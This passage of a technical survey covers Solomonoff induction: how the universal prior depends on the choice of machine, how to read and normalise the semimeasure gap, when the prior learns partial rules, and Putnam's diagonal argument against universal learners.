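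The proposal may also give up universality. Özkural argues that no machine can be larger than the observable universe, which contains only a finite amount of information. If there are only finitely many possible machines and each emits a single message, then at any sufficiently great length there are strings that no machine emits. These strings would have probability zero, whereas M gives every string a positive probability.

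The most telling difficulty, which Özkural raises, is that Solomonoff had already found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information. Hard problems are not practical to solve without such information. Özkural therefore adds a memory bank of prior knowledge and conditions the physical prior on its contents. Two observers with different memory banks will make different predictions, so the prior is subjective again, as Özkural intends. The physics in this scheme was also learned by induction, which makes it an awkward starting point for a theory of how to learn from scratch.

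### Machines that emulate one another

Müller tried to find natural machines without any outside standard. In the coin-tossing example, the contrived machine can easily imitate the ordinary one, but the reverse is hard. Perhaps unnatural machines are in general the ones that are hard for other machines to imitate.

Müller makes this precise by observing that a universal machine, after reading one random bit, processes the rest of its input as a possibly different machine would. Feeding in more random bits, while allowing only inputs that leave the machine universal, produces a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk had a stationary distribution, a set of probabilities that another step leaves unchanged, these probabilities could serve as the machines' weights. The contrived machine would get a low weight because the walk would seldom reach it.

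No stationary distribution exists on the set of all universal machines. Müller proves this with a series of machines M₁, M₂, M₃, .... Machine Mᵢ reads i bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine, and otherwise it turns into the next machine in the series. A random walk that starts at M₁ moves to the next machine with probability 1/2, then 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.29, so there is at least that chance that the walk never returns to M₁. A walk that may never return in this way does not settle into fixed long-run frequencies.

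Stationary distributions do exist on some smaller sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine returns to a fixed universal machine whenever a certain string appears in its input, so the walk cannot drift away. But the set depends on the chosen string and machine. Müller also shows that renaming the outputs of every machine in a suitable set gives another equally suitable set.

A second proof explains the failure better. The set of all universal machines is unchanged by any computable renaming of their outputs, so a stationary distribution would have to give a string the same probability as any string that a renaming could replace it with. Infinitely many strings would then share one probability, which would have to be zero. Müller compares renaming to a choice of data format, such as whether to list the positions of gas particles before their velocities, and concludes that every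 attempt to remove the dependence on the machine must fail.

Müller's machines print finite strings and stop, but a similar argument applies to monotone machines. Suppose a relabelling inverts the digit immediately after a particular string x and leaves every other digit alone. This relabelling is computable and preserves prefixes. A prior that stayed the same under it would have to give x0 and x1 equal probabilities. A prior that stayed the same under all such relabellings would, after normalisation, give every next bit a probability of one half, and so would never learn anything. A prior that learns must therefore treat some labels differently from others. Müller's conclusion is thus an objection to anyone who wants to favour no encoding, but not to someone who has a reason to favour one.

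### Neth's dilemma

Neth argues that defenders of Solomonoff induction cannot give both of their usual answers to critics, because computable approximations of the priors need not converge. They usually answer the charge of arbitrariness by pointing out that the priors converge, and the objection that nobody can compute the priors by pointing out that computable approximations exist.

In this argument, an approximation is a computable probability measure, since one could not otherwise use it to make coherent predictions. By Putnam's argument, every such measure gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may rule out different sequences, and then the Blackwell-Dubins theorem does not apply. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart that if one measure gives positive probability to an event that another rules out, the first also gives positive probability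 to the two moving towards maximal disagreement as they are updated on the same data.

Two simple measures illustrate this. One assigns probability 1 to every bit being 0, and the other models the bits as independent fair coin flips. After any number of zeros, the first gives probability 1 that the next bit will be 0, and the second gives one half. The first also still gives probability 1 that all future bits will be 0, while the second gives probability 0.

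Nobody would offer either of these as a serious approximation to a universal prior, and Neth proves only that convergence is not guaranteed, not that reasonable approximations will diverge. But it is hard to say which approximations are reasonable. Sterkenburg observes that any computable method counts as an approximation to some universal prior, because we can choose a machine on which that method runs first and stop the calculation there. We could require all approximations to rule out the same sequences, but they would then share an assumption about the world that goes beyond computability. Using more computing time as the record grows doesn't help either, because if an algorithm decides when to stop calculating, the whole procedure is still a computable predictor.

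Neth considers the objection that the approximations are only tools for reporting an observer's real probabilities, which come from the universal prior itself. This objection would avoid the dilemma if an observer could have an uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that any physical system can, but leaves open what it takes for someone to have one prior rather than another. The dilemma also doesn't affect someone who gives only the first answer and accepts that nobody can compute the priors.

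### When a finite constant is too large

Convergence in the long run may not help someone who has to make a prediction today. Carlsmith complains that the case for the universal distribution relies on fudge factors that are finite but can be enormous. This seems right, because such a factor is harmless only when the evidence is large compared with it. If two observers' priors can differ by a factor of up to 2^1000, evidence that favors one hypothesis over another by a factor of a million doesn't guarantee that they will agree, though it would satisfy most scientists.

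The constant can do more damage when a prediction affects what the predictor will see. In 2015, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter studied agents, programs that choose actions to collect rewards and use a universal prior to predict the results. According to Young's summary, they showed that any behavior can be optimal for such an agent on some universal machine. Suppose the machine has a very short code for a world in which an agent that departs from a certain routine even once never receives another reward. An agent with this prior keeps to the routine, so it never learns that the prediction is false. A predictor that only watches can recover from a bad prior because it sees the next bit whatever it expected.

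### Every Bayesian has to choose a prior

Bayesians start from a prior and update it on the evidence, so they must also ask where the prior comes from. Subjective Bayesians hold that it expresses a person's own assumptions and that honest people may differ. On this view, an observer's machine is their prior in another form, and the disagreement after a single 0 in the toy case is ordinary. Neth agrees that the dependence on the machine creates no new problem for subjective Bayesians.

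The reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the claim that made the universal prior attractive, that it determines what someone should expect before they make any assumptions about which patterns are likely. It also means giving up the argument that simplicity, measured by a neutral standard, favours green emeralds over grue ones. Universal priors still have an advantage over an arbitrary collection of Bayesian priors, because for any two of them there is a single finite limit, for all sequences, on how much worse one can do than the other. This is not true of computable priors in general.

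To get the same definite probability, two observers have to agree on a machine and, because of Müller's encoding theorem, on an encoding.

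## A stream of observations that can stop

Two observers who use the same machine and the same encoding have the same value of M for every record, but they may still disagree about the next bit. After a single 0, an observer who uses the toy prior directly gives another 0 a probability of 17/30, while one who normalises it gives 17/26. They differ because normalising removes the probability that no more bits will come.

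Because the program 111 prints a single 0 and then nothing, the probabilities of 00 and 01 add up to 13/16, which is 1/8 less than the probability of 0. The other three programs print forever, so this is the toy prior's only gap.

A universal prior has a gap after every record, because a universal machine can run any program and stop after a chosen number of bits. If the prefix that tells the machine to stop after n bits has k digits, the probability of stopping after any record of n bits is at least 2^(−k). A million has a shorter description than most numbers of its size, so this lower bound is higher after exactly a million bits than after most nearby numbers of bits. But we have no reason to expect lamps or thermometers to fail more often at such moments.

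### Why the gaps have to stay

The obvious remedy, deleting the programs that stop printing, requires identifying them, and Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that no algorithm can do this. For any computation, we can write a program that prints a 0, runs the computation, and prints endless 0s if the computation finishes. This program stops printing if and only if the computation runs forever, so an algorithm that could recognise programs that stop printing would solve the halting problem.

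We can still define the prior left after the deletion. In the toy case, deleting program 111 leaves a total probability of 7/8, of which 13/16 belongs to outputs that begin with 0. After the total is rescaled to 1, the probability of a first 0 is 13/14. For a universal machine, the resulting prior is harder to approximate than M. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that for at least one universal machine it is not even limit-computable. An algorithm could guess that a program prints forever and withdraw the guess whenever the program pauses. But it cannot distinguish a long pause from a permanent one, so its guesses may never stop changing.

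Including programs that stop also allows the class of priors to have a universal member. Without them, any list of machines an algorithm could produce would leave out some computable measure, for the same reason that a source can always produce the opposite of a computable predictor's forecast. A universal machine therefore has to imitate some machines that stop, which it can do only by sometimes stopping itself. Sterkenburg compares this to ordinary computing, where a universal program exists for the functions that may fail to give an answer, but not for those that always give one.

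### Ending as a third outcome

Campbell, in *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability*, argues that the gap is a "feature" rather than a "bug". Suppose a black box falls to Earth and stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. It may next stamp a 0, stamp a 1, or never stamp anything again. After a 0, the toy prior gives these outcomes probabilities of 17/30, 9/30 and 4/30. Campbell thinks a predictor should leave out the third outcome only if they know that the box will never stop, which nobody knows of any real source. He also cites the statistician Chris Wallace's example of a process that prints data about each stable isotope in order of atomic weight. The list ends at lead-208, and a good predictor should expect it to end there.

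This reading is mathematically consistent. Wyeth and Hutter prove that every semimeasure that gives the empty string probability 1 corresponds to exactly one probability measure on finite and infinite strings together. Under that measure, the gap after x is the probability that the output is x and then stops. In the toy case, the output stops after a single 0 with probability 1/8 and continues forever with probability 7/8.

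Each gap in M is a weighted sum of the gaps in its hypotheses, so M also dominates computable hypotheses about when a stream will end. Campbell concludes that M's predictions converge whether or not the source can stop. A normalised prior gives every ending probability zero, so it has no such guarantee for sources that can stop.

An observer watching the tape can't confirm the third outcome, that the stream has ended for good. M puts no limit on how long a program may take between two bits, so a program that takes a million years to print the next one still counts as continuing.

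### What survivors learn about the risk

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) study agents that use a universal prior to choose actions. They interpret the gap as an agent's estimate of the probability that it is about to die, meaning that it will make no more observations and take no more actions. They prove that if the agent keeps surviving, this estimate tends to zero, whatever the true risk.

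Suppose that a stream of fair coin flips has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending before each bit. An observer gives equal weight to this risky hypothesis and to a safe one, under which the flips never end. Each bit that arrives is slightly more likely under the safe hypothesis. After 10,000 bits, the risky hypothesis has only about 1/22,000 of the weight of the safe one, and the observer puts the risk at the next step at about 1 in 22 million, although the true risk is still 1 in 1,000. Only the end of the stream could be evidence for the risky hypothesis, and the observer cannot learn from that.

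This result is compatible with the convergence that Campbell relies on, because the convergence theorem limits the total error averaged over all the ways the stream might go, and most of these streams end early. In the example, a stream lasts about 1,000 bits on average. Even an observer who always put the risk at zero would have an expected total squared error of only about 0.001 in the probability of stopping. Campbell's guarantee is therefore correct but gives long-lived observers almost no information about small risks.

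An agent that avoids a danger does not become overconfident about it in this way. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can walk off a cliff but never does. Its survival is no evidence about what would happen if it stepped off, so it can keep believing that the fall would kill it.

The postulates of Müller's theory of observer states use the normalised prior, so every state has a next state and the sequence cannot end. Müller lists "subjective immortality" among the theory's consequences in extreme situations.

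### Writing the ending into the record

Sterkenburg objects to reading the gap as the probability that the stream ends. Defenders of the binary setting say that we can encode any prediction problem in bits, and if so, we can encode the ending too. For example, we could write 10 for an observed 0, 11 for an observed 1, and 00 for "the stream has ended". The record 01 followed by an ending becomes 1011 followed by endless 0s. The encoded stream never stops, and M gives the ending a probability as it does any other event.

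Martin and colleagues consider a similar device, an extra signal that repeats forever after the agent dies and carries zero reward. They prove that every policy has the same expected reward whether the model of the environment uses this signal or a gap. They take this as a sign that both definitions capture something fundamental about death. The result also means that such an agent doesn't need the gap to represent death.

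A universal prior over the encoded stream still has a gap after every string. After 1011, for instance, it assigns some probability to 00, which marks an ending, and some to the encoded stream stopping without that marker. If the marked ending is the observer's death, it is hard to say what the unmarked ending would be. This seems a strong objection to treating the gap as the probability of death in general.

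However, the encoding requires someone or something to write 00. A computer that stores a sensor's readings could do this when the sensor fails. An observer waiting for an answer could write "not yet" every minute, so the record would continue even if the answer never came. But people cannot add an entry to their own experience after it has ended. The gap therefore represents an ending more naturally if the bits record experience than if they come from a log that something else keeps.

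### The gap as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat the missing probability as ignorance. On this view, a program that stops printing has failed to give a prediction, rather than predicted that the world will end. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match the chance of death.

The prior then stands for a set of probability measures, called a credal set. Each measure gives every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does, and may divide the missing probability among the possible continuations in any way. After a 0 in the toy case, the missing 4/30 could all go to another 0, all go to a 1, or be split between them, so the probability of another 0 is between 17/30 and 21/30.

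The choice between these readings can change what someone should do. Wyeth and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. The safe action always earns a reward of 1. The risky action earns 2, but each time there is a one-half chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. A reward at the first step counts at half its value, a reward at the second step at a quarter, and so on. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, while always choosing the risky one is worth 2/3 if an ending means no further reward.

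If the gap represents ignorance, a cautious chooser might assume the worst continuation. Rewards in this environment are never below 1, so even the worst continuation earns 1 at every step, and the risky policy is then worth 4/3. Whether the safe or the risky policy is better therefore depends on how the gap is interpreted, although the semimeasures are the same.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two calculations agree when the smallest possible reward is zero, so the difference is easy to miss. They also point out that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

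### Sharing out the missing probability

Solomonoff removed the gap with the normalisation that Müller's postulates use, dividing M(x0) and M(x1) by their sum. The normalised probability of a whole string x, written M_norm(x), is the product of the resulting predictions for its successive bits. In the toy case, the probabilities of a 0 and a 1 after a first 0 stay in the ratio 17 to 9, but the probability of the string 00 rises from 17/32, or about 0.53, to about 0.61. Normalising never lowers a string's probability, so M_norm keeps M's dominance, as Leike and Hutter note, and the main convergence theorem still holds.

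Deleting the programs that stop and rescaling what remains also removes the gap. So does letting each program that stops continue with fair coin flips, which in the toy case divides the missing probability equally between 0 and 1. The table compares the results on the toy machine.

| Treatment of the gap | First bit is 0 | After 0, next bit is 0 | After 0, next bit is 1 | After 0, no more bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
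| Ending as a third outcome | 15/16 | 17/30 | 9/30 | 4/30 |
| Ignorance | 15/16 | 17/30 to 21/30 | 9/30 to 13/30 | not an outcome |
| Solomonoff's normalisation | 15/16 | 17/26 | 9/26 | 0 |
| Deleting and rescaling | 13/14 | 17/26 | 9/26 | 0 |
| Continuing with coin flips | 15/16 | 19/30 | 11/30 | 0 |

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, consider Solomonoff's normalisation method the most attractive, both philosophically and technically, but grant that there are others. Campbell sees no compelling reason to prefer any of them. He also reports the mathematician Robert Solovay's objection that, for every normalisation, the effect on the relative probabilities has no limit on some sequence.

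### What normalisation costs

M is lower semicomputable, but M_norm is only limit-computable. Any other normalisation that keeps dominance also loses lower semicomputability. If an algorithm can approach a measure from below, it can also approach it from above, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1. A lower semicomputable measure is therefore computable, and no computable measure dominates all the others.

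The loss matters less if we only want to predict the next bit. The predictions of M are already only limit-computable, and they remain limit-computable after normalisation.

Sterkenburg asks why, if we accept a limit-computable measure, we shouldn't just use a mixture of all the limit-computable measures. If we don't require the predictor to be computable in any sense, a mixture of only the computable measures is simpler still. This mixture has no gap to explain, and it assumes only that the data come from a computable measure, which Sterkenburg finds more natural than assuming that they come from a semimeasure.

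We can also build a limit-computable prior with the same basic guarantee without using semimeasures. We list every algorithm that might take a string and return, as an exact fraction, the probability that the next bit is 1. Wherever an algorithm gives no answer, or an answer that isn't between 0 and 1, we use one half instead. Every algorithm then defines a measure, and so does a weighted mixture of them all. To approximate the mixture, we start with one half everywhere and replace it whenever a valid answer arrives. Each entry changes at most once, so the estimates settle. The mixture dominates every computable measure because, for each one, some algorithm on the list assigns probabilities at least as large, up to a constant factor.

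So the convergence theorem alone gives no reason to prefer M_norm to a mixture of measures. The reason to prefer M_norm to M is stronger, because Lattimore and colleagues found that normalising changes what the prior can learn when only some of the bits follow a rule.

Whether to normalise depends on what the bits record. If they come from a sensor whose battery may run out, and the data don't mark the failure, then a prior that assigns zero probability to the sequence ending is wrong about the sensor. If a clock adds an entry every minute whatever happens, the record cannot end while the clock runs. M is the same function in both cases, so choosing a prior over observations requires deciding separately whether observation can end.

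## A stream in which only some of the bits follow a rule

Johnston worried that a more powerful observer might be a randomiser, whose extra answers nobody can predict. If those answers are fair coin flips, they don't stop M's predictions from converging. Suppose a record alternates between coin flips and checks of a lamp that is always on. A record of 2n bits has probability 2^(−n) if every lamp bit is 1, and zero otherwise. An algorithm can calculate these probabilities, so the source is a computable measure and the main convergence theorem applies. With probability one, M's predictions tend to 1 for the lamp and to one half for the flips, and no predictor can do better than one half on fair flips.

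*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) reports that the exceptional sequences on which M fails to converge can include some that pass every algorithmic test of randomness.

The harder case is a source that no computable measure describes, mixed with bits that do follow a rule.

### Repeated bits

In the standard example, each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, as in 00 11 00 00 11, and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. The odd bits might record whether each program in a list eventually stops. No algorithm can produce that sequence, but Hutter points out that any child would soon predict the even bits. In 2009 it was unknown whether Solomonoff induction would learn to predict them too.

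The convergence theorem doesn't settle whether M learns to predict the even bits, because it requires a computable measure for the whole record, including the odd bits. We could try the measure that treats each odd bit as a fair coin flip and each even bit as a copy of the bit before it. M dominates this measure, so its total log loss on 2n bits is at most n bits plus a constant. But if M loses only 400 bits on the first 1,000 odd bits, this limit still allows it to lose 600 on the even bits.

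Online classification has the same form. For each input in turn, a predictor predicts the label and then learns the correct one. In an example from Lattimore and colleagues, each image of a written character is followed by the character's code. The rule that links images to codes may be simple even if no computable measure describes the images.

In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) consider sorting films into colour and black-and-white. A computable measure over films, if one exists, may be very complex. If it takes a billion bits to describe, the convergence theorem guarantees only that the total squared error is at most about 350 million, however simple the classifier is.

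### Why the normalised prior learns the rule

A rule here is an algorithm that reads the record so far and outputs 0, 1 or "no prediction". Lattimore and colleagues require it to finish on every string. They proved that if such a rule makes infinitely many predictions on a sequence and is never wrong, then the probability that the normalised prior M_norm gives to the correct bit tends to 1 at the places where the rule predicts. The result holds for every such sequence, not just with probability one, but it doesn't cover the bits that the rule leaves unpredicted.

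The proof compares M(x) with m(x), the probability that a universal machine, fed coin flips as its program, prints exactly x and then halts. The machine's programs mark their own end. Suppose the rule predicts the next bit. Call the record with the correct bit added "right" and the record with the other bit added "wrong".

1. An output can break the rule for the first time only once, and an algorithm that watches the output can halt the program at that point. It can therefore turn every program whose output begins with "wrong" into one that prints exactly "wrong" and halts. So M(wrong) is at most a constant times m(wrong).
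2. A program that prints a string and halts needs only a short addition to flip the last bit. So m(wrong) and m(right) agree within a constant factor.
3. The probability that M_norm gives to the incorrect bit is M(wrong)/(M(wrong) + M(right)). By the first two steps, it is at most a constant times m(right)/M(right).
4. Along every infinite sequence, m(x)/M(x) tends to zero.

An endless sequence of zeros illustrates the last step. One short program prints the whole sequence, so the value of M on the first n zeros never falls below some fixed positive number. But a program that prints exactly n zeros and halts has to contain a description of n, so the value of m on the same string tends to zero as n grows.

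For the general form of this step, Lattimore and colleagues relied on an unpublished 2010 note by Steffen Lempp, Joseph Miller, Selwyn Ng and Dan Turetsky, which they cite as private communication. Miller gave a copy to Andreev and Kumok (2014), who restate its result in *The sum 2^(KM(x)−K(x)) over all prefixes x of some binary sequence*. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but their theorems make the note unnecessary.

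### Where the unnormalised prior fails

Without normalisation, M can fail to predict even repeated bits. Lattimore and colleagues prove this by building records after which M gives almost all its probability to the stream ending.

For a given number n, the construction starts with the empty string and runs the algorithm that approaches M from below. Whenever the algorithm shows that adding one of the two bits would give a string with probability above 2^(−n), the construction adds the other bit. Each addition discards more than 2^(−n) of probability, so the additions must stop at some string z. M(z0) and M(z1) are then at most 2^(−n) each. But z is much more probable, because n determines the whole construction and can be described in about 2 log n bits. For n = 30, ignoring constant factors, M(z) is at least 1/900, while M(z0) and M(z1) add up to at most 2^(−29). Under M, the chance that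 any bit follows z is therefore at most about two in a million.

Lattimore and colleagues join such strings together and write every bit twice. On the resulting sequence, M's probability for the even bits does not converge to 1, but it never falls below a certain positive number, and the probability of the incorrect bit tends to zero. M's probability for the even bits fails to converge to 1 only because M keeps assigning some probability to the stream ending.

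Bauwens and Kuznetsov suspect that some priors lack this defect. They count any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others as a prior, which is a wider class than the priors that universal machines generate.

### How the errors add up

M_norm's error on a bit is the probability it gives to the incorrect value. If an algorithm can produce the whole sequence, the errors add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, where k is the length of the sequence's description in bits. Lattimore and colleagues suggested that a similar limit, proportional to the complexity of the rule, might hold when the rule fixes only some of the bits.

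Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that it does not, even for the rule "every even bit is 0". For infinitely many lengths N, there is a record of N bits that obeys this rule and on which the errors at the even bits add up to at least a constant times

log N / (log log N)².

This grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the expression is about 1.1 for a million bits and about 10 for 2^1024 bits.

The errors add up because M always gives some probability to the next bit breaking the rule. Let x be the odd-numbered bits so far. A program that prints exactly x and halts needs only a short addition to insert the zeros and then print a 1 where the rule requires a 0. The error is therefore at least a constant times m(x)/M(x). Andreev and Kumok had shown that these ratios add up to infinity along some infinite sequences. If we put a 0 after every bit of such a sequence, M_norm's errors on those zeros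 also add up to infinity.

The errors still tend to zero. They behave like the numbers 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whose sum grows without limit but whose squares add up to less than 1. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that for any rule an algorithm can check, the squares of the errors have a finite sum, as do all powers above 1. If the squares have a finite sum, the errors must tend to zero, so this gives a new proof that M_norm learns the rule.

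### The game behind the bounds

Bauwens and Kuznetsov derive their bounds from a game that Andreev and Kumok devised. Alice and Bob play on the tree of all bit strings. Alice places weights on strings, up to a total of 1. Bob has one unit of flow at the empty string and sends it down the tree, splitting it where the tree branches. They take turns, and neither can take anything back. Alice wins if, along some path, the ratios of her weight to Bob's flow, each raised to a chosen power, add up to more than an agreed limit.

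Alice's weight on a string represents the probability that M assigns to the rule being broken just after it. Bob's flow through the string is the probability that some other hypothesis assigns to the string. If Bob has a computable winning strategy, his flow is a lower semicomputable semimeasure. M dominates it, so a limit on the ratios becomes a limit on M_norm's errors. A winning strategy for Alice shows how large the errors can be.

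If Alice had to place all her weights at the start, Bob could divide his flow in proportion to the weights below each branch, and the ratios on any path would add up to at most 1. She can do better by waiting. In a small example from Andreev and Kumok, Alice begins with weights of 1/4 on 0 and 1/4 on 00.

- If Bob sends less than half his flow to 0, the ratios at 0 and 00 already add up to more than 1.
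- If he sends more than half, Alice puts her remaining 1/2 on the string 1. Less than half the flow can get there, so the ratio is above 1.
- If he sends exactly half, he must pass it all on to 00 to keep the sum down to 1. Alice then puts her remaining 1/2 on 01. At most half the flow can reach 01, so the ratio there is at least 1, and the weight on 0 adds at least another 1/4.

By combining such moves deeper in the tree, Alice can exceed any limit on the plain sum of the ratios.

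Bob can still restrict how many ratios are large. For any whole number C, he can wait until C strings on one path have ratios above 1/C, and then send just enough extra flow along that path to bring one of the ratios down to 1/C. One unit of flow is always enough for this, because Alice's weights add up to at most 1. Fewer than C ratios on any path then stay above 1/C. If Bob could do this for every C at once, the ratios on a path could be as large as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, but no larger. Doing it for many values of C takes a little more flow, but the squares of the ratios still have a finite sum.

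### What the bounds mean for a rule of k bits

If the rule has a k-bit program, Bob's hypothesis takes about k bits to describe, because his strategy uses the rule, and its weight in M is roughly 2^(−k). M_norm's errors may therefore be about 2^k times as large as the ratios in the game. Squaring that factor and allowing for some smaller ones gives a limit of k⁴ · 4^k on the sum of squared errors. For classifiers that run within a fixed computable time limit, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove a much lower limit of k³ · (log k)⁴. The table gives both limits, without their unknown constant factors, and the limit for a sequence that is computable as a whole.

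| k | Whole sequence computable: sum of errors | Classifier with a time limit: sum of squared errors | Any checkable rule: sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 120,000 | 10^10 |
| 20 | 14 | 2.8 million | 2 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 69 | 1.9 billion | 2 × 10^68 |

The number of times M_norm's error exceeds one tenth is at most 100 times the limit on the total squared error. For a general rule of 100 bits, this guarantee is useless in practice, though these are upper limits and the true totals may be much smaller. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial limit also holds for general rules. The growth rates are more informative than the figures. At 100 bits, one more bit in the program multiplies the general limit by slightly more than four but raises the classifier limit by only about 4 per cent.

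The classifier limit is lower because Bob can play against all the classifiers of up to k bits at once, so his hypothesis needs to specify only k. At each label, he favours the prediction that most of the remaining classifiers make. Each time that prediction is wrong, at least half of them are ruled out, which can happen only about k times before a single classifier is left. This works because all classifiers predict at the same places, whereas general rules may predict different bits. The time limit is necessary so that an algorithm can list the classifiers, cutting off any that run too long.

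Someone who knows in advance which bits are inputs can do better still. Bauwens and Kuznetsov discuss an "online" prior that takes each input as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. Whatever the inputs are, its errors on the labels add up to at most k ln 2 plus a constant, without normalisation. M's errors on the labels have no such limit, even when every label is 0, because M also assigns probabilities to the inputs.

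### How much has to be predictable

Johnston tentatively assumed that we can eventually predict the more powerful observer perfectly. Against a randomiser, it is enough that a computable rule fixes the bits we care about. The other bits can be coin flips, uncomputable facts, or even the choices of someone who reacts to our predictions. We don't have to know the rule or where it applies.

Recording the unpredictable bits may even help us predict the others. Suppose that every minute we record whether a radio crackles and then whether a lamp flickers, and that the lamp flickers exactly when the radio has just crackled. M_norm learns to predict the lamp even if nothing can predict the radio. If we recorded only the lamp, there might be no rule to learn. But the theorem doesn't help if the bits we care about are the randomiser's answers and nothing earlier in the record determines them.

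Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same theorems to an agent that uses a universal prior to predict both its own actions and its observations. They treat the actions as arbitrary because the process that produces them is outside the prior's hypotheses. For some sequences of actions, the unnormalised prior can fail to learn even an environment that returns each action as the next observation. The normalised prior learns any deterministic computable environment. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent would ever choose the actions that cause the failure.

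### Conditions on the rule

The rule must never be wrong on the actual sequence. We can write a finite number of exceptions into a longer rule, but not an endless series with no pattern. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that involve chance. Suppose each even bit repeats the previous bit with probability 0.9. If the odd bits are coin flips, the main convergence theorem applies. If they are arbitrary, nobody has proved that the probability M_norm gives to a repeat converges to 0.9. Lattimore and colleagues left this question open, and Wyeth and Hutter think a positive answer is unlikely.

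The algorithm for the rule must also finish, by giving a prediction or abstaining, on every opening part of the observed sequence. Lattimore and colleagues proved that it need not finish on other strings. Suppose a record lists programs, each followed by the first bit of its output. The rule "run the program and predict its first bit" would never finish on a program that prints nothing, but this doesn't matter if the record contains no such programs.

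If the record instead states whether each program stops, a rule could run the program and predict a 1 if it stops. This rule is never wrong, but when a program runs forever, so does the rule, and it never abstains. The proof then fails because an algorithm can no longer find the first mistake in every output. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem is false for such rules but have not proved it.

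## A source that always does the opposite of what is predicted

Unlike coin flips, Johnston's other unpredictable observer, the anti-inductor, depends on predictions. It computes which bit a predictor assigns a lower probability and outputs that bit. How much harm this does depends on the predictor. A source that opposes a simple predictor is itself simple, and a better predictor can predict it.

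### Opposing Laplace's rule

Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for predicting events from their past frequency. If a record of n bits contains k ones, the rule assigns probability (k + 1)/(n + 2) to the next bit being a 1. Suppose a source always produces the bit with the lower assigned probability, or a 0 if the two are tied.

| Record so far | Laplace's probability of a 1 | What the source produces |
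|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 01 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 010 | 2/5 | 1 |
| 0101 | 1/2 | 0 |

The source prints 010101… forever. Laplace's rule never gives the correct next bit a probability above one half. Its log loss over the first 1,000 bits is about 1,005 bits, slightly worse than the 1,000 bits from treating every bit as a coin flip. Yet after the first bit, predicting the opposite of the previous bit is always right. The toy prior, for example, never loses more than 2 bits in total on this sequence.

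### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument extends this to every computable predictor, showing that none converges on all computable sequences. In Sterkenburg's short proof, a source calculates a given computable predictor's next prediction, then produces a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The source is an algorithm because the predictor is one, so the sequence is computable. But the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, so its predictions do not converge to the truth.

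A predicted probability of exactly one half would cause the same endless wait as a temperature of exactly 20 degrees. The source can avoid this by calculating the probability to within 0.05 and using that approximation to choose its next bit. The predictor then gives that bit a probability of at most 0.55, which still rules out convergence.

Putnam was arguing against the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who wanted to define numerically how far evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) explains in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine* that Putnam took the aim of this programme to be a universal learning machine and argued that no such machine could exist. One of Putnam's examples was the hypothesis that the objects at prime-numbered positions in a series are red. Carnap replied that no physicist would take such a law seriously, and that he would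 consider only laws in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of the observations just before it. Carnap thus avoided the example by giving up the claim to find every computable pattern.

Putnam thought that working scientists could do what Carnap's definition could not, by keeping a list of the hypotheses people had proposed and always using the first one that the data had not refuted. If anyone proposed the true hypothesis, the scientists would eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, points out that this depends on where the hypotheses come from. If an algorithm supplies them, the method will miss some computable patterns. If something uncomputable supplies them, the method as a whole is uncomputable, and a follower of Carnap could ask to use the same source.

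### Why M escapes and its predictions do not

The same argument explains why no computable measure dominates all the others. Suppose one did. The source that opposes it produces a computable sequence, and some computable measure gives that sequence probability 1. By dominance, the probability our measure gives to the first n bits could never fall below some fixed positive number. But that probability is at most 0.55^n, which eventually falls below any positive number.

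This construction does not work against M because no algorithm can carry out the instruction "produce the bit with the smaller value of M". An algorithm can approach M(x0) and M(x1) only from below, so if its estimates so far are 0.30 and 0.25, the second may still overtake the first. This lets M dominate every member of its own class, but its probabilities for the next bit then sum to less than one.

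The contradiction arises again with M's predictions. Sterkenburg uses another diagonal argument to prove that they are not lower semicomputable. Suppose an algorithm could approach every prediction from below.

1. Start with a row of 1s. An endless row of 1s is computable, so M's probability for another 1 eventually exceeds one half. The algorithm can confirm this for some length of row, since its estimates never overshoot. It searches until it finds such a length.
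2. At that point, write a 0. M had given it a probability below one half.
3. Write 1s again until the algorithm confirms that another 1 has a probability above one half, then write another 0, and continue in this way for ever.

The resulting sequence is computable, so M's predictions must converge to the actual bits. But infinitely many of those bits are 0s to which M assigned probability less than one half, so the algorithm cannot exist.

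M's predictions are still limit-computable, so a predictor could calculate them with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program stops. But a source with the same device could calculate them too and do the opposite. A stronger prior, built from universal machines with access to a halting oracle, would learn to predict this source. However, a halting oracle would not be enough to calculate the stronger prior's own predictions, just as ordinary algorithms are not enough to calculate M's, and a source with a still stronger device could do the opposite of those predictions. Sterkenburg notes that both diagonal proofs carry over to every level of the arithmetical hierarchy, the standard ranking of degrees of uncomputability.

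### The anti-inductor against M

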